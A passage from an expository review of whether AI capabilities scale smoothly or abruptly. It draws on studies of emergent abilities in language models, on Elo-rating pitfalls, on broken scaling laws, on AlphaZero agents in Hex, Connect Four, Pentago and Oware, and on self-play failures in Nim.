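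In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against prediction error instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the error fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, all three models scored at chance level until their error fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

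To see whether the scoring caused this, Du and colleagues switched to two continuous measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The first, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, also began to rise at about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this measure to make a jump disappear. Here it did improve before the threshold, but that can happen without any knowledge of the subject. On a four-option question, a model that always puts full confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 only because it is less confident. Since the Brier scores before the threshold were no better than 0.75, Du and colleagues concluded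 that the models were still guessing.

What they found is a corner rather than a leap. They describe performance on these tests as a function of the prediction error L:

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here η is the threshold, performance is measured relative to guessing, and f increases as the error falls. The Hex law has the same shape at its lower end, where agents first rise above random play. But the corner is easier to predict in Hex, where it moves regularly with board size, so small boards indicate where it will be on a large one. Du and colleagues located theirs by training models past it. Its value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because it depends on the training data they used and how they split text into tokens.

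Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation of how improvement can look both gradual and abrupt. Two training runs with identical settings can differ in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained small language models on addition problems of up to 35 digits, with hundreds of seeds per model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, because only some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped when successes became the majority.

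A smooth rise in average performance can look like a break when researchers report the median run or train only one model per size. In an invented example, a failed run scores 20% and a successful one 90%, and the share of runs that succeed at four model sizes is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The average score rises from 41% to 52%, 59% and 69%, but the median run scores 20% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump somewhere, but with different random seeds could see it elsewhere or not at all.

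The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer. They also saw clusters in a more realistic setting. They reset part of the final layers of Qwen2.5, a family of publicly available language models, at random and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, 80 restarts of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% accuracy, which failed to answer in the required format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was consistently around or above 25%.

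One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even in the distribution of results. No single-layer network learned a method for longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared when networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the units that let a network relate one part of its input to another. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs didn't succeed until the networks were considerably larger, so the jump in a typical scaling curve would have made the minimum look larger than it was.

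Other researchers have found sudden changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous properties of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, and reports that several shifted at the same time. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

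These studies bear most directly on whether a game-playing agent can improve suddenly with more compute. They are much weaker evidence about larger boards, because only the addition experiment tests models on longer problems, and it concerns size transfer. Still, the finding about seeds reveals a gap in the Hex evidence. Jones trained about 200 agents on seven board sizes, roughly 30 per size, varying the network and the length of training, and he doesn't report repeated runs with the same settings. The compute frontier keeps only the best result. If the runs were alike and one in ten succeeded, there would be a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 runs. If one in a hundred succeeded, the chance would be only 26%. A gradual fall in the success rate could therefore leave the frontier unchanged over several board sizes and then appear as a sudden drop. Jones saw no such drop up to 9×9,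 but his frontier doesn't show how reliably training works.

### Breaks that an average can hide

A researcher who looks only at average error can also miss a real break. In the results of Du and colleagues, average prediction error fell steadily throughout training, while scores on four of the twelve tests showed no improvement at first and then began to rise.

An Elo rating is also an average, over all the positions that come up in an agent's games. Suppose that agents on boards up to 6×6 handle a certain edge pattern correctly and that agents on 7×7 always get it wrong. If the pattern decides one game in ten, and the agent would otherwise win half of those games, its score against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 45%, a drop of only 35 Elo points. Jones could compare ratings between boards only through his zero point, which he knew to within about 50 points, so he could miss the complete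 loss of this skill.

Matches between related agents can hide even more. Agents trained with the same code may have the same blind spots, and if none of them can exploit a particular mistake, an agent that makes it loses no games as a result. Their ratings can keep rising as they improve in other respects, even though a perfect player would still beat them the same way every time. This happens in Nim, where ratings rise while the agents continue to misjudge many positions. Jones's matches against MoHex partly guard against this problem, but only his top-ranking agents played in them.

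### Ratings when strength is not transitive

Elo's assumption that strength is transitive can also create a false break or hide a real one. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where the assumption fails completely. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, each wins half its games in a tournament, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply that every match is even, but in each pairing the same player always wins.

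Elo ratings can depend on which agents are in the tournament. Suppose agent A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If each pair plays equally often, all three have the same rating. If a second copy of B joins, A gains another opponent that it usually beats, and C gains another that it usually loses to. Fitting Elo ratings to the new results puts A about 44 points above B and 88 points above C, even though none of the agents has changed. The new ratings predict that A will score 62% against C, but its actual score is still 25%.

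Similarly, a group of agents with a shared weakness on one board could shift that board's ratings and bend the curve there. Jones's single-opponent ratings make this an unlikely explanation for the smoothness in Hex. In a game with more cycles, rating agents against a single opponent would itself be biased towards those that happened to do well against that opponent.

### Curves that include bends

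Some researchers build changes of direction into the fitted curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* multiplies an ordinary power law by one factor B for each bend:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} B_1(x) B_2(x) \cdots B_n(x), \qquad \text{each } B(x) = \frac{1}{[1 + (x/d)^{1/f}]^{cf}}$$

In this equation, x is the quantity being varied, such as compute, and y is the measure of performance, such as an error rate. As x grows without limit, y approaches a. The constant b sets the overall level, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment when both axes are logarithmic. Each of the n bends has three parameters: its location d, the change in slope c, and its sharpness f, with smaller values of f making a sharper bend. The term in brackets is close to 1 and has no effect when x is far below d, but when x is far above d it behaves like a power of x and makes the curve steeper or shallower.

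The formula often extrapolates well. On image-classification tasks, it gave the most accurate forecasts in 69% of cases, compared with 14% for the next best of four older formulas. On language tasks, it was best in 75% of cases. But in most of these tests, the data used for the fit already covered the area around a bend, and the held-out points lay beyond it. The results therefore show that the formula can follow a curve through a bend that has begun to appear, which is easier than predicting a bend before there is any sign of it in the data.

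A sharp bend leaves almost no trace in advance. Take a curve with a equal to zero and one bend, where c is 1 and f is 0.25, and suppose the data stop at a tenth of d. At that point the term for the bend is

$$\left(1 + 0.1^{4}\right)^{-0.25} \approx 0.99998$$

The curves with and without the bend differ by less than 0.003% over the whole range of the data. This is far less than the noise in any training experiment, so no fitting method could choose between them from the data alone. At ten times d, however, they differ by a factor of ten. A gentler bend, with f equal to 1, would change the value by 9% at the edge of the data, so careful measurements might reveal it.

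*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that its formula, given enough segments, can fit any smooth curve of one variable. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the fitted bends are real. There is hardly enough data to fit the formula to performance against board width, because Jones has data for only seven widths, while a curve with one bend has six parameters and a curve with two has nine.

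*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods for fitting scaling laws give a single best estimate, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. Such a method starts with a set of curves considered plausible beforehand and gives more weight to those that agree with the data, so its forecast can include a range of uncertainty that reflects what the data leave open. But the weight it gives to a sharp bend well beyond the data comes almost entirely from the starting assumptions, so only testing in that region can rule the bend out.

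Schaeffer and colleagues say that some abilities may appear abruptly because the underlying law changes, and others only because of how researchers score them, so the two explanations are compatible.

### What a convincing test needs

To test for a break, researchers should train agents on each board size with several compute budgets, ranging from too small for perfect play to large enough for performance to level off. They can then compare board sizes by the best performance at each budget, or by the compute needed to reach a given rating. They can also check whether a drop in performance moves to a different board size when the budget changes, which a single budget can't show.

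Researchers also need to tune the settings at each board size. If they choose the learning rate and the amount of search on 5×5 boards and keep them for 9×9, a drop in performance may only mean that those settings don't suit the larger board. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* notes that the methods that work best at small scale are often not the best at large scale. Every board should get a similar amount of tuning, because extra tuning on the largest ones could hide a decline. Jones adjusted the maximum network size and length of training for each board but kept the search at 64 nodes throughout.

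Researchers need to run more seeds at each problem size than they usually do. If a fifth of runs fail, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no failures, and still an 11% chance with ten runs. Researchers should publish every run's result, because neither the average nor the best run shows whether the results form two clusters.

The ratings need an absolute anchor, such as a perfect player or a set of solved positions. This is harder to get on larger boards, and Jones had no perfect Hex opponent beyond 9×9. Positions from late in the game would partly solve the problem, because so few cells are empty that a solver can finish the analysis even on a large board. They would reveal errors shared by a whole group of agents, but little about play in the opening.

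The test should include several measures from the start. Elo suits forecasting, the win rate shows the practical effect, and accuracy on solved positions gives partial credit. Measuring accuracy separately for different kinds of position could reveal that an agent has lost one skill even when its average accuracy declines smoothly. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

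The researcher should hold out some board sizes and, before looking at those results, choose the form of the curve, the measures and the acceptable error in Elo points. At least two of the held-out sizes should lie beyond any suspected break, because one bad result could be a tuning failure or the start of a steeper slope. If the forecast fails at the same size for several budgets, in most seeds, and in accuracy as well as Elo, there is a break for that training method. Repeating the experiment with a different kind of network can help show whether the game or the method causes the break. If the new agents show no break at that size, the original method was the cause.

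## Why strength might change smoothly, and whether other games agree

The fitted Hex law describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. A good explanation would predict which other games behave like Hex and suggest where to look for exceptions. Researchers have proposed that a game works like a contest of random draws, and that playing strength is the sum of many small skills.

### A contest of random numbers

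Jones describes a toy model that he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Suppose one player draws C₁ numbers and the other C₂, all independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each of the C₁ + C₂ numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player holds C₁ of them, so its chance of winning is

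$$P = \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with compute in place of playing strength. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time. With ten times as much, its odds are 10 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. These odds hold whatever the shape of the distribution. Fogelson and colleagues describe an equivalent lottery, in which players hold tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw picks the winner. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves the same result for an agent that attempts a problem several times independently and keeps its best attempt.

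Jones suggests that Hex agents might each have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, with the better strategy winning the game. An agent with double its opponent's compute would then win about 67% of the time, which only approximately matches the expected score of 71% under the fitted Hex law. This difference adds up between random and perfect play. On a 9×9 board, going from one to the other takes over 4,000 times as much compute under the fitted law, but would take about 45,000 times as much at the 400 Elo points per tenfold increase that the pool model implies.

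The measured slope also depends on what counts as compute. It is 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in the main fit, but about 300 on 9×9 boards if search compute stays constant. The model's slope of 400 lies between the two, so the match may be partly a coincidence of how one counts compute. Jones says that, on his evidence, the match can only be considered serendipity.

The toy model has no perfect play, since more draws always help, but a ceiling is easy to add. Suppose each draw has a small chance ε of producing a perfect strategy, and two perfect players win half their games each. An agent with C draws then has an expected score against a perfect opponent of

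$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{C}\right]$$

While C is far below 1/ε, this is about εC/2, so ten times as much compute still adds about 400 points. Once C is several times 1/ε, the score levels off at 50%. The model thus reproduces the climb and the upper flat stretch of the Hex frontier. To match the results for different boards, ε would have to shrink about sevenfold with each added row, but nothing in the model requires that. If ε shrank sevenfold per row up to 6×6 and then a thousandfold at 7×7, the model would fit the resulting break equally well. So it gives a reason to expect smooth change with compute, but no reason to expect the same with board size.

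Even for compute, the slope is not always 400. Liu and colleagues gave four language-model agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code, and rated the best solution found at each budget. Early on, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 in the pooled results, so additional tokens would have been better used starting afresh than continuing. The budgets were for work on a single problem rather than training, but the results show that agents can do better or worse than independent draws.

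### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board and try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board 90 degrees. A Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves, while a Pentago player can have 288. Games lasted about 25 moves on average in Connect Four and 17 in Pentago.

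The networks were fully connected, like those in the Hex experiments, but had a fixed number of layers of 4 to 256 neurons each. Neumann and Gros kept most settings at the defaults of a public software library, used 300 search simulations per move, and repeated each training run with six random seeds. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Using a perfect solver, they confirmed that the Connect Four ratings levelled off at perfect play. For Pentago, they instead used their best agent with ten times as much search and a database of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

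Every network first trained for 10,000 steps, long enough that compute no longer limited its strength. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters until the agents approached perfect play. Bradley-Terry strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When compute was limited, the best agents' strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games.

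Together, these two laws predict the best network size N for a given amount of compute C. Along the frontier, strength is proportional both to N^0.88 and to C^0.55, so

$$N \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.63}$$

With ten times as much compute, the best network is about four times as large. The network sizes of the best agents closely followed this prediction in both games.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports somewhat similar slopes for its two single-player video games, where one agent "beats" another by scoring higher on the same level. The table compares the results.

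| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent of strength | Expected score with double compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 400 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Hex | 510 | 1.28 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

The smooth relation between Elo and compute also holds in other games, but the two-thirds win rate does not. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex has such a steep slope. They suggest that the cause could be the type of game, or the fact that the Hex networks grew in depth as well as width. The agreement among the other four games may be a coincidence, because the video-game agents used a different learning algorithm, different networks and no search.

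The Connect Four and Pentago results also fill two gaps in the Hex evidence. A frontier made from the best runs can hide a growing number of failures, but Neumann and Gros found nearly the same exponents when they averaged over all six seeds. They also re-rated the Connect Four agents using only games against versions of the solver weakened to different degrees. The exponent for network size hardly changed, so a weakness shared by all the agents probably doesn't explain the regularity.

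But they did not vary the size of either board, so their experiments show how strength changes with network size and compute in two fixed games, not how it changes as one game grows. The closest connection is that two games with very different numbers of moves have the same slope, much as the Hex law uses one slope for all boards. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes a similar finding by Hilton and colleagues in single-agent games, where harder tasks needed more compute but had the same exponents. Even with a shared slope, the compute needed could jump abruptly from one board size to the next. If 7×7 Hex needed a thousand times as much compute as 6×6, its curve could have the same slope but start much further to the right.

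### Many small skills

Another explanation allows for sudden learning but predicts that it will be hard to see. Michaud and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2023 and called it the quantization model. They assume that a task consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", that a network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most frequently useful ones first.

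Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with frequency proportional to 1/k². The most common skill then accounts for 61% of all occasions, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. When the network learns a skill, its errors on the occasions that call for that skill disappear at once, but after the first few skills its total error falls too little to notice. A network with the ten most common skills fails on 5.8% of occasions, and one with the hundred most common fails on 0.6%.

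More generally, if frequency falls as 1/k^α, with α greater than 1, the error that remains after n skills is proportional to n^(1−α). If each skill takes up the same amount of a network's capacity, a network with N parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to N. Its avoidable error is then

$$L - L_\infty \propto N^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here L is the total error and L∞ is the part that no network can remove. A series of sudden steps has produced a smooth power law.

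On this account, a larger board would add skills and change how often each one matters. Strength would decline smoothly with board size as long as no single skill decided a large share of games. An abrupt change would be more likely in a game where one skill affects almost every position and can't be learned in parts. Computing parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, is such a skill, and perfect play in Nim depends on it.

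### Testing the idea in board games

Neumann and Gros tested this account on AlphaZero in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Neumann and Gros counted how often each board position occurred in the agents' training games and found similar power laws, with exponents between about 0.75 and 1.05 in four games.

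Branching alone produces roughly this pattern. If players choose at random among b moves at each turn and no two sequences lead to the same position, the starting position appears in every game, each position after one move appears in one game out of b, and each position after two moves appears in one out of b². A position d moves into the game therefore has a frequency of 1/b^d and a rank of roughly b^d. This makes frequency roughly inversely proportional to rank, though it falls in steps because positions at the same depth are equally frequent. The rules of Connect Four and Pentago smooth out most of these steps.

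The researchers then measured how accurately Connect Four networks predicted the result from each position under perfect play. Larger networks were more accurate overall, and networks were generally most accurate on the most frequent positions. These are mostly early positions, which are harder to analyse because so much of the game remains. A conventional solver took exponentially longer on them than on rare ones. So what the networks learn first appears to depend more on frequency than on difficulty, as the quantization model assumes.

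This may also explain an odd result in the earlier experiments. When Neumann and Gros tested agents on Connect Four positions reached by random moves, larger networks predicted the results hardly any better than small ones, even though they played much better. Random moves lead to many positions that skilled players seldom reach, so improvement on common positions would barely affect that test.

However, the agents didn't show the sudden steps that the account depends on. If a network has learned skills only up to some rank, its error should jump at that rank, but in Connect Four the error rose smoothly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* attributes this to using positions as stand-ins for skills, since one skill can apply to many positions and one position can require several skills. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment could not have distinguished skills learned suddenly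 from skills that improve gradually.

The formula doesn't apply directly to these games either. It predicts falling error only if α is greater than 1, but most measured exponents were at or below 1. The exponents for skills could differ from those for positions, but nobody has a list of an agent's skills to check this.

A further experiment varied how randomly trained agents chose their moves. With less randomness, the agents repeated popular games more often, which made the frequency curve steeper in its tail. The exponent relating strength to network size also changed, even though the agents were equally likely to play optimal moves throughout that range of randomness. This suggests that the distribution of positions affects the scaling law. But the two exponents did not rise in proportion to each other, contrary to the quantization model's prediction, and at the lowest randomness settings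 75 to 90% of the positions visited came from the popular games rather than from the tail.

### Games where larger networks play worse

In checkers and Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board of twelve pits and capture some of them, Elo rose regularly with network size up to a point and then abruptly began to fall. Perfect play did not cause the decline, because Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. This counts as an abrupt change because a curve fitted to the smaller networks would have predicted further improvement. However, it happened as the network grew, rather than as the board did.

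Neumann and Gros first saw the problem in Oware and suspected that it came from their board encoding, which used a list of whole numbers instead of ones and zeros. Large networks had similar trouble in a toy game with decimal inputs, but that trouble went away when the current network kept generating the practice games until a new one beat it.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* offers a different explanation, based on captures. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and games end in a huge variety of positions, but in Oware and checkers, captures empty the board, so many games pass through the same few endings. For example, there are only 992 ways to place the last two kings in checkers. In a ranking of Oware positions by frequency, late positions abruptly came to dominate at about rank 160 and made up more than 80% of the positions beyond it.

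Larger Oware networks predicted results better from these late positions and worse from the openings. The loss matters more than the gain, because search can easily handle a position with a few seeds left, while the opening requires judgement. Across training checkpoints of the largest network, accuracy on openings rose and then fell, while accuracy on endings kept rising. The proposed reason is that the likely result of an opening changes as the agent improves, while the correct answer for an ending hardly changes. Repeated changes to the training target can leave some neurons inactive, which reduces what the network can learn.

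The researchers present this mechanism as a hypothesis. The pattern is harder to see in checkers, where late positions become common only gradually. The researchers also say that simply removing late positions from Oware training would not solve the problem. If they are right about captures, Hex should not show this failure, because its stones never leave the board.

A compute frontier can hide such a reversal. In Oware, the oversized networks were not the best agents at any level of compute, so the frontier continued in a straight line without them. Its slope was about 150 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, although the training problems make that figure uncertain. Anyone who relied on the size law to build a larger network would still have got a weaker player.

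*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found a milder irregularity in Craftax. The best network size generally grew with compute, but the trend reversed between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. The paper connects the reversal with "Ray interference", in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another and training stalls. It concludes that some environments may not have a scaling law.

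### Hex concepts inside the trained agents

If strength is made of separate skills, we should be able to find some of them in the Hex agents. Lovering and colleagues looked for nine patterns that human players learn, including the bridge, connections to an edge, and "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. They mainly studied one of Jones's strongest 9×9 agents, a network with eight layers of 512 neurons, using about 20 checkpoints saved during training.

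They used two kinds of test. For the first, they generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, some containing it and others with its stones scattered, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activity of the network's neurons. To check that the classifier was reading the pattern from the network and not just learning it on its own, they compared its accuracy with that of a second classifier trained on boards with shuffled cells. For the second test, they set up positions that the agent could win only by using the pattern correctly, for example by completing a bridge after the opponent had intruded on it. For dead cells, the agent passed the test if it avoided filling them.

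By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It began to improve on these tests about halfway through training and could reliably use the bridge about 60% of the way through. The full agent, with search, passed the tests before the network could choose the right moves alone. The patterns became easier to detect in the network's activity even later. This order makes sense because the network learns to imitate moves that search has found. The agent never fully learned to avoid dead cells, and still filled them in about a quarter of the tests.

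The results give only limited support to the idea that skills appear suddenly. The agent's preference for the correct move began to strengthen before it started passing the tests, which suggests gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail test can't detect until late. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show how quickly a skill appeared. Jones spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the percentages appear to refer to checkpoints rather than compute. If the checkpoints covered four orders of magnitude, for example, the halfway point would come after 1% of the compute, and each checkpoint would use about 1.6 times as much compute as the one before.

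Lovering and colleagues also found no obvious order in which the agent learned the patterns. It improved on simple and complex patterns in parallel, at about the same time as the network began to represent which cells are neighbours, information not built into its design. The quantization model suggests that the agent should learn common patterns clearly before rare ones. But the patterns humans have named may not match the skills the network learns, and the study didn't measure how often each pattern arises in play.

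Their agents all played on 9×9 boards. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on agents trained at each smaller size, which would show whether a pattern appears in the agents as soon as the board is large enough for it. That would be the most direct check on Jones's idea of a minimum complexity for new insights.

### Other board sizes and the history of Go

No published study seems to have repeated the Hex experiment in another game, training new agents at each of several board sizes and fitting a law to the results. *AlphaViT* (2024) comes closest, comparing several AlphaZero-style agents on small and large boards in games including Connect Four and Gomoku, where players try to line up five stones. In Gomoku, all the new designs came close to AlphaZero's strength on the small board, but only some versions of one design did so on the large board, so the effect of board size may depend on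 the network. But two sizes are too few to show whether a decline is smooth, and the ratings for the two boards have no common zero point.

The history of computer Go provides some rougher evidence. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that techniques that had produced superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello reached only amateur level in Go. But on the 9×9 board, programs that used Monte Carlo tree search caught up with professionals much earlier. Fuego beat a top professional in an even 9×9 game in 2009, while no program beat a professional without a handicap on the full 19×19 board until AlphaGo did in 2015. Hex had a similar lag. Computers first surpassed humans on large boards in 2020, according to Jones, and by then MoHex already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

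These dates confirm that larger boards are much harder, but they don't show an abrupt change. Programs, hardware and research effort all changed in the meantime, and AlphaGo added neural networks to tree search. The human standard also differs between boards, since professionals train mainly on 19×19. A smooth increase in difficulty could easily produce a lag of several years. If the compute needed in Go rose sevenfold with each added row, as it does for perfect play in Hex, 19×19 would need about 280 million times as much as 9×9.

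## Nim, where learning fails as heaps are added

Nim is far simpler than Hex, and a person can learn to play it perfectly in a few minutes. But agents that learn it by self-play get worse very quickly as the game grows. In the main experiment, adding two heaps reduced a partly competent network to near-random moves.

### The rule for perfect play

A game of Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position. Hex and chess are not impartial, because each player has their own stones or pieces.

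Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, a binary number computed from the heap sizes. When the sizes are written in binary, one above another, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in every other column. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making a move that brings the nim-sum to zero.

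| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum here is 1001 in binary, which is 9. To bring it to zero, the player must flip the 8s and 1s digits of one heap. This has to be the heap of nine, because flipping the 8s digit of any other heap would make it larger. Flipping both digits of 1001 gives 0000, so the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine. This leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a nim-sum of zero. Any move by the opponent then changes one heap and makes the nim-sum nonzero, and the first player can restore it to zero each time until no counters are left.

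Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, so changing any single bit changes the answer. *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, points out that many boards that look different are therefore strategically the same. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are lost for the player to move, and so are two heaps of 6. Boards that look alike can have different outcomes, as when 1, 3, 5 and 7 is lost but 1, 3, 5 and 6 is won.

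By the Sprague-Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a Nim heap of some size. When several such games are played side by side, the nim-sum of those sizes determines which player can force a win.

### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a separate AlphaZero-style agent on each of three sizes of Nim. The policy and value networks shared an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The input had a 1 for each counter still in play and a 0 for each counter taken, with a separator between heaps. The LSTM had the same width at every size, because extra layers made training unstable. Training ran for about 500 iterations.

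| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting heaps | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 |
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Possible first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network accuracy | about 90% | just over 60% | about 50% |

Zhou and Riis counted the value network as correct if its output was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. They counted the policy network as correct if the move it rated most probable was a winning one. The policy network did much better than random choice on five heaps, but its accuracy on seven was almost the same as random.

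The agents' Elo ratings were more encouraging. After each iteration, the new agent played all its predecessors and no other opponents. Its rating rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six. On seven heaps it rose at first, then levelled off after about 420 iterations. A rising rating shows that an agent improved on its earlier versions, which it can do by learning a few positions that come up often. The training error also fell, even on seven heaps. The networks fitted the results of their own games increasingly well but learned very little about which positions are really won.

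### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent when the game starts from its usual position, perhaps by steering play into positions it plays well. An expert finds the best move in every position that can arise from legal play.

They illustrate the gap with a board that has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes one of the 100 single counters, so neither player has a real choice and the opponent runs out of moves first. An agent can therefore become a champion by memorising one opening move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the players have left the heap of two alone and removed some single counters. There it has to work out the parity of up to 100 bits, because the winning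 move takes both counters from the larger heap if an even number of single counters remains, and one counter from it if an odd number remains.

Jones rated his Hex agents on games from the empty board, which tests whether they are champions. His best agents could still misjudge positions that good players never reach, and their ratings would not show it. The accuracy figures in Nim test for expertise, which is a harder standard. The seven-heap agent met neither standard, because it could not find a winning move even from the starting position.

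### Search without guidance

From the five-heap start, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. From the six-heap start, which has a nim-sum of 2, the policy network gave 92.8% to one of the winning moves, taking two counters from the heap of three. From the seven-heap start, it rated all 49 moves about equally, and the value network gave every resulting position a value close to zero, which means even odds.

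Zhou and Riis then ran the search from that position for more than 4 million simulations, about 42,000 times as many as in training, and report that it still identified none of the winning moves. The starting nim-sum is 15, so the winning moves take 3 from the heap of nine, 7 from the heap of eleven or 11 from the heap of thirteen. Their table mistakenly lists taking 7 from the heap of nine, which leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses, and gives no figure for taking 3. The other two winning moves received 1.15% and 0.65% of the simulations, compared with about 2% each if the simulations were split equally among all 49 moves.

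The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, so a program could solve it by working backwards from the end and evaluating each position once. Four million simulations should therefore be more than enough, but tree search guided by uninformative networks spreads them over lines of play without identifying the good ones.

A policy network that is confidently wrong can hinder the search even more. In the five-heap position 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. The reported percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. In a six-heap position, the four moves the network rated most probable were also losing moves, but the top one had a probability of only 47.4%. The search favoured the winning move after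 65,536 simulations, and did so with near certainty by 4 million.

Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, shows a mild form of the same weakness. Zhou and Riis tested it on an endgame built to imitate a small Nim position. Its policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network evaluated the winning move correctly, and the search switched to that move after examining a few positions. In seven-heap Nim, neither network distinguished good moves from bad, so neither could guide the search.

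### What the accuracy figures measure

Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the score of random guessing, but most Nim positions are won for the player to move. A position is lost only if its nim-sum is zero. On the five-heap board, there are 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 ways to fill the heaps that start with one, three, five and seven counters. For each, exactly one size of the nine-counter heap makes the nim-sum zero. So only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost, and a network that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time.

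The value network reached this accuracy, 90%, on five heaps, where Zhou and Riis tested it on every position. That figure alone doesn't show that the network learned more than to give the same answer for every position. It did learn more, since it correctly rated the position left by taking the heap of nine as lost for the opponent.

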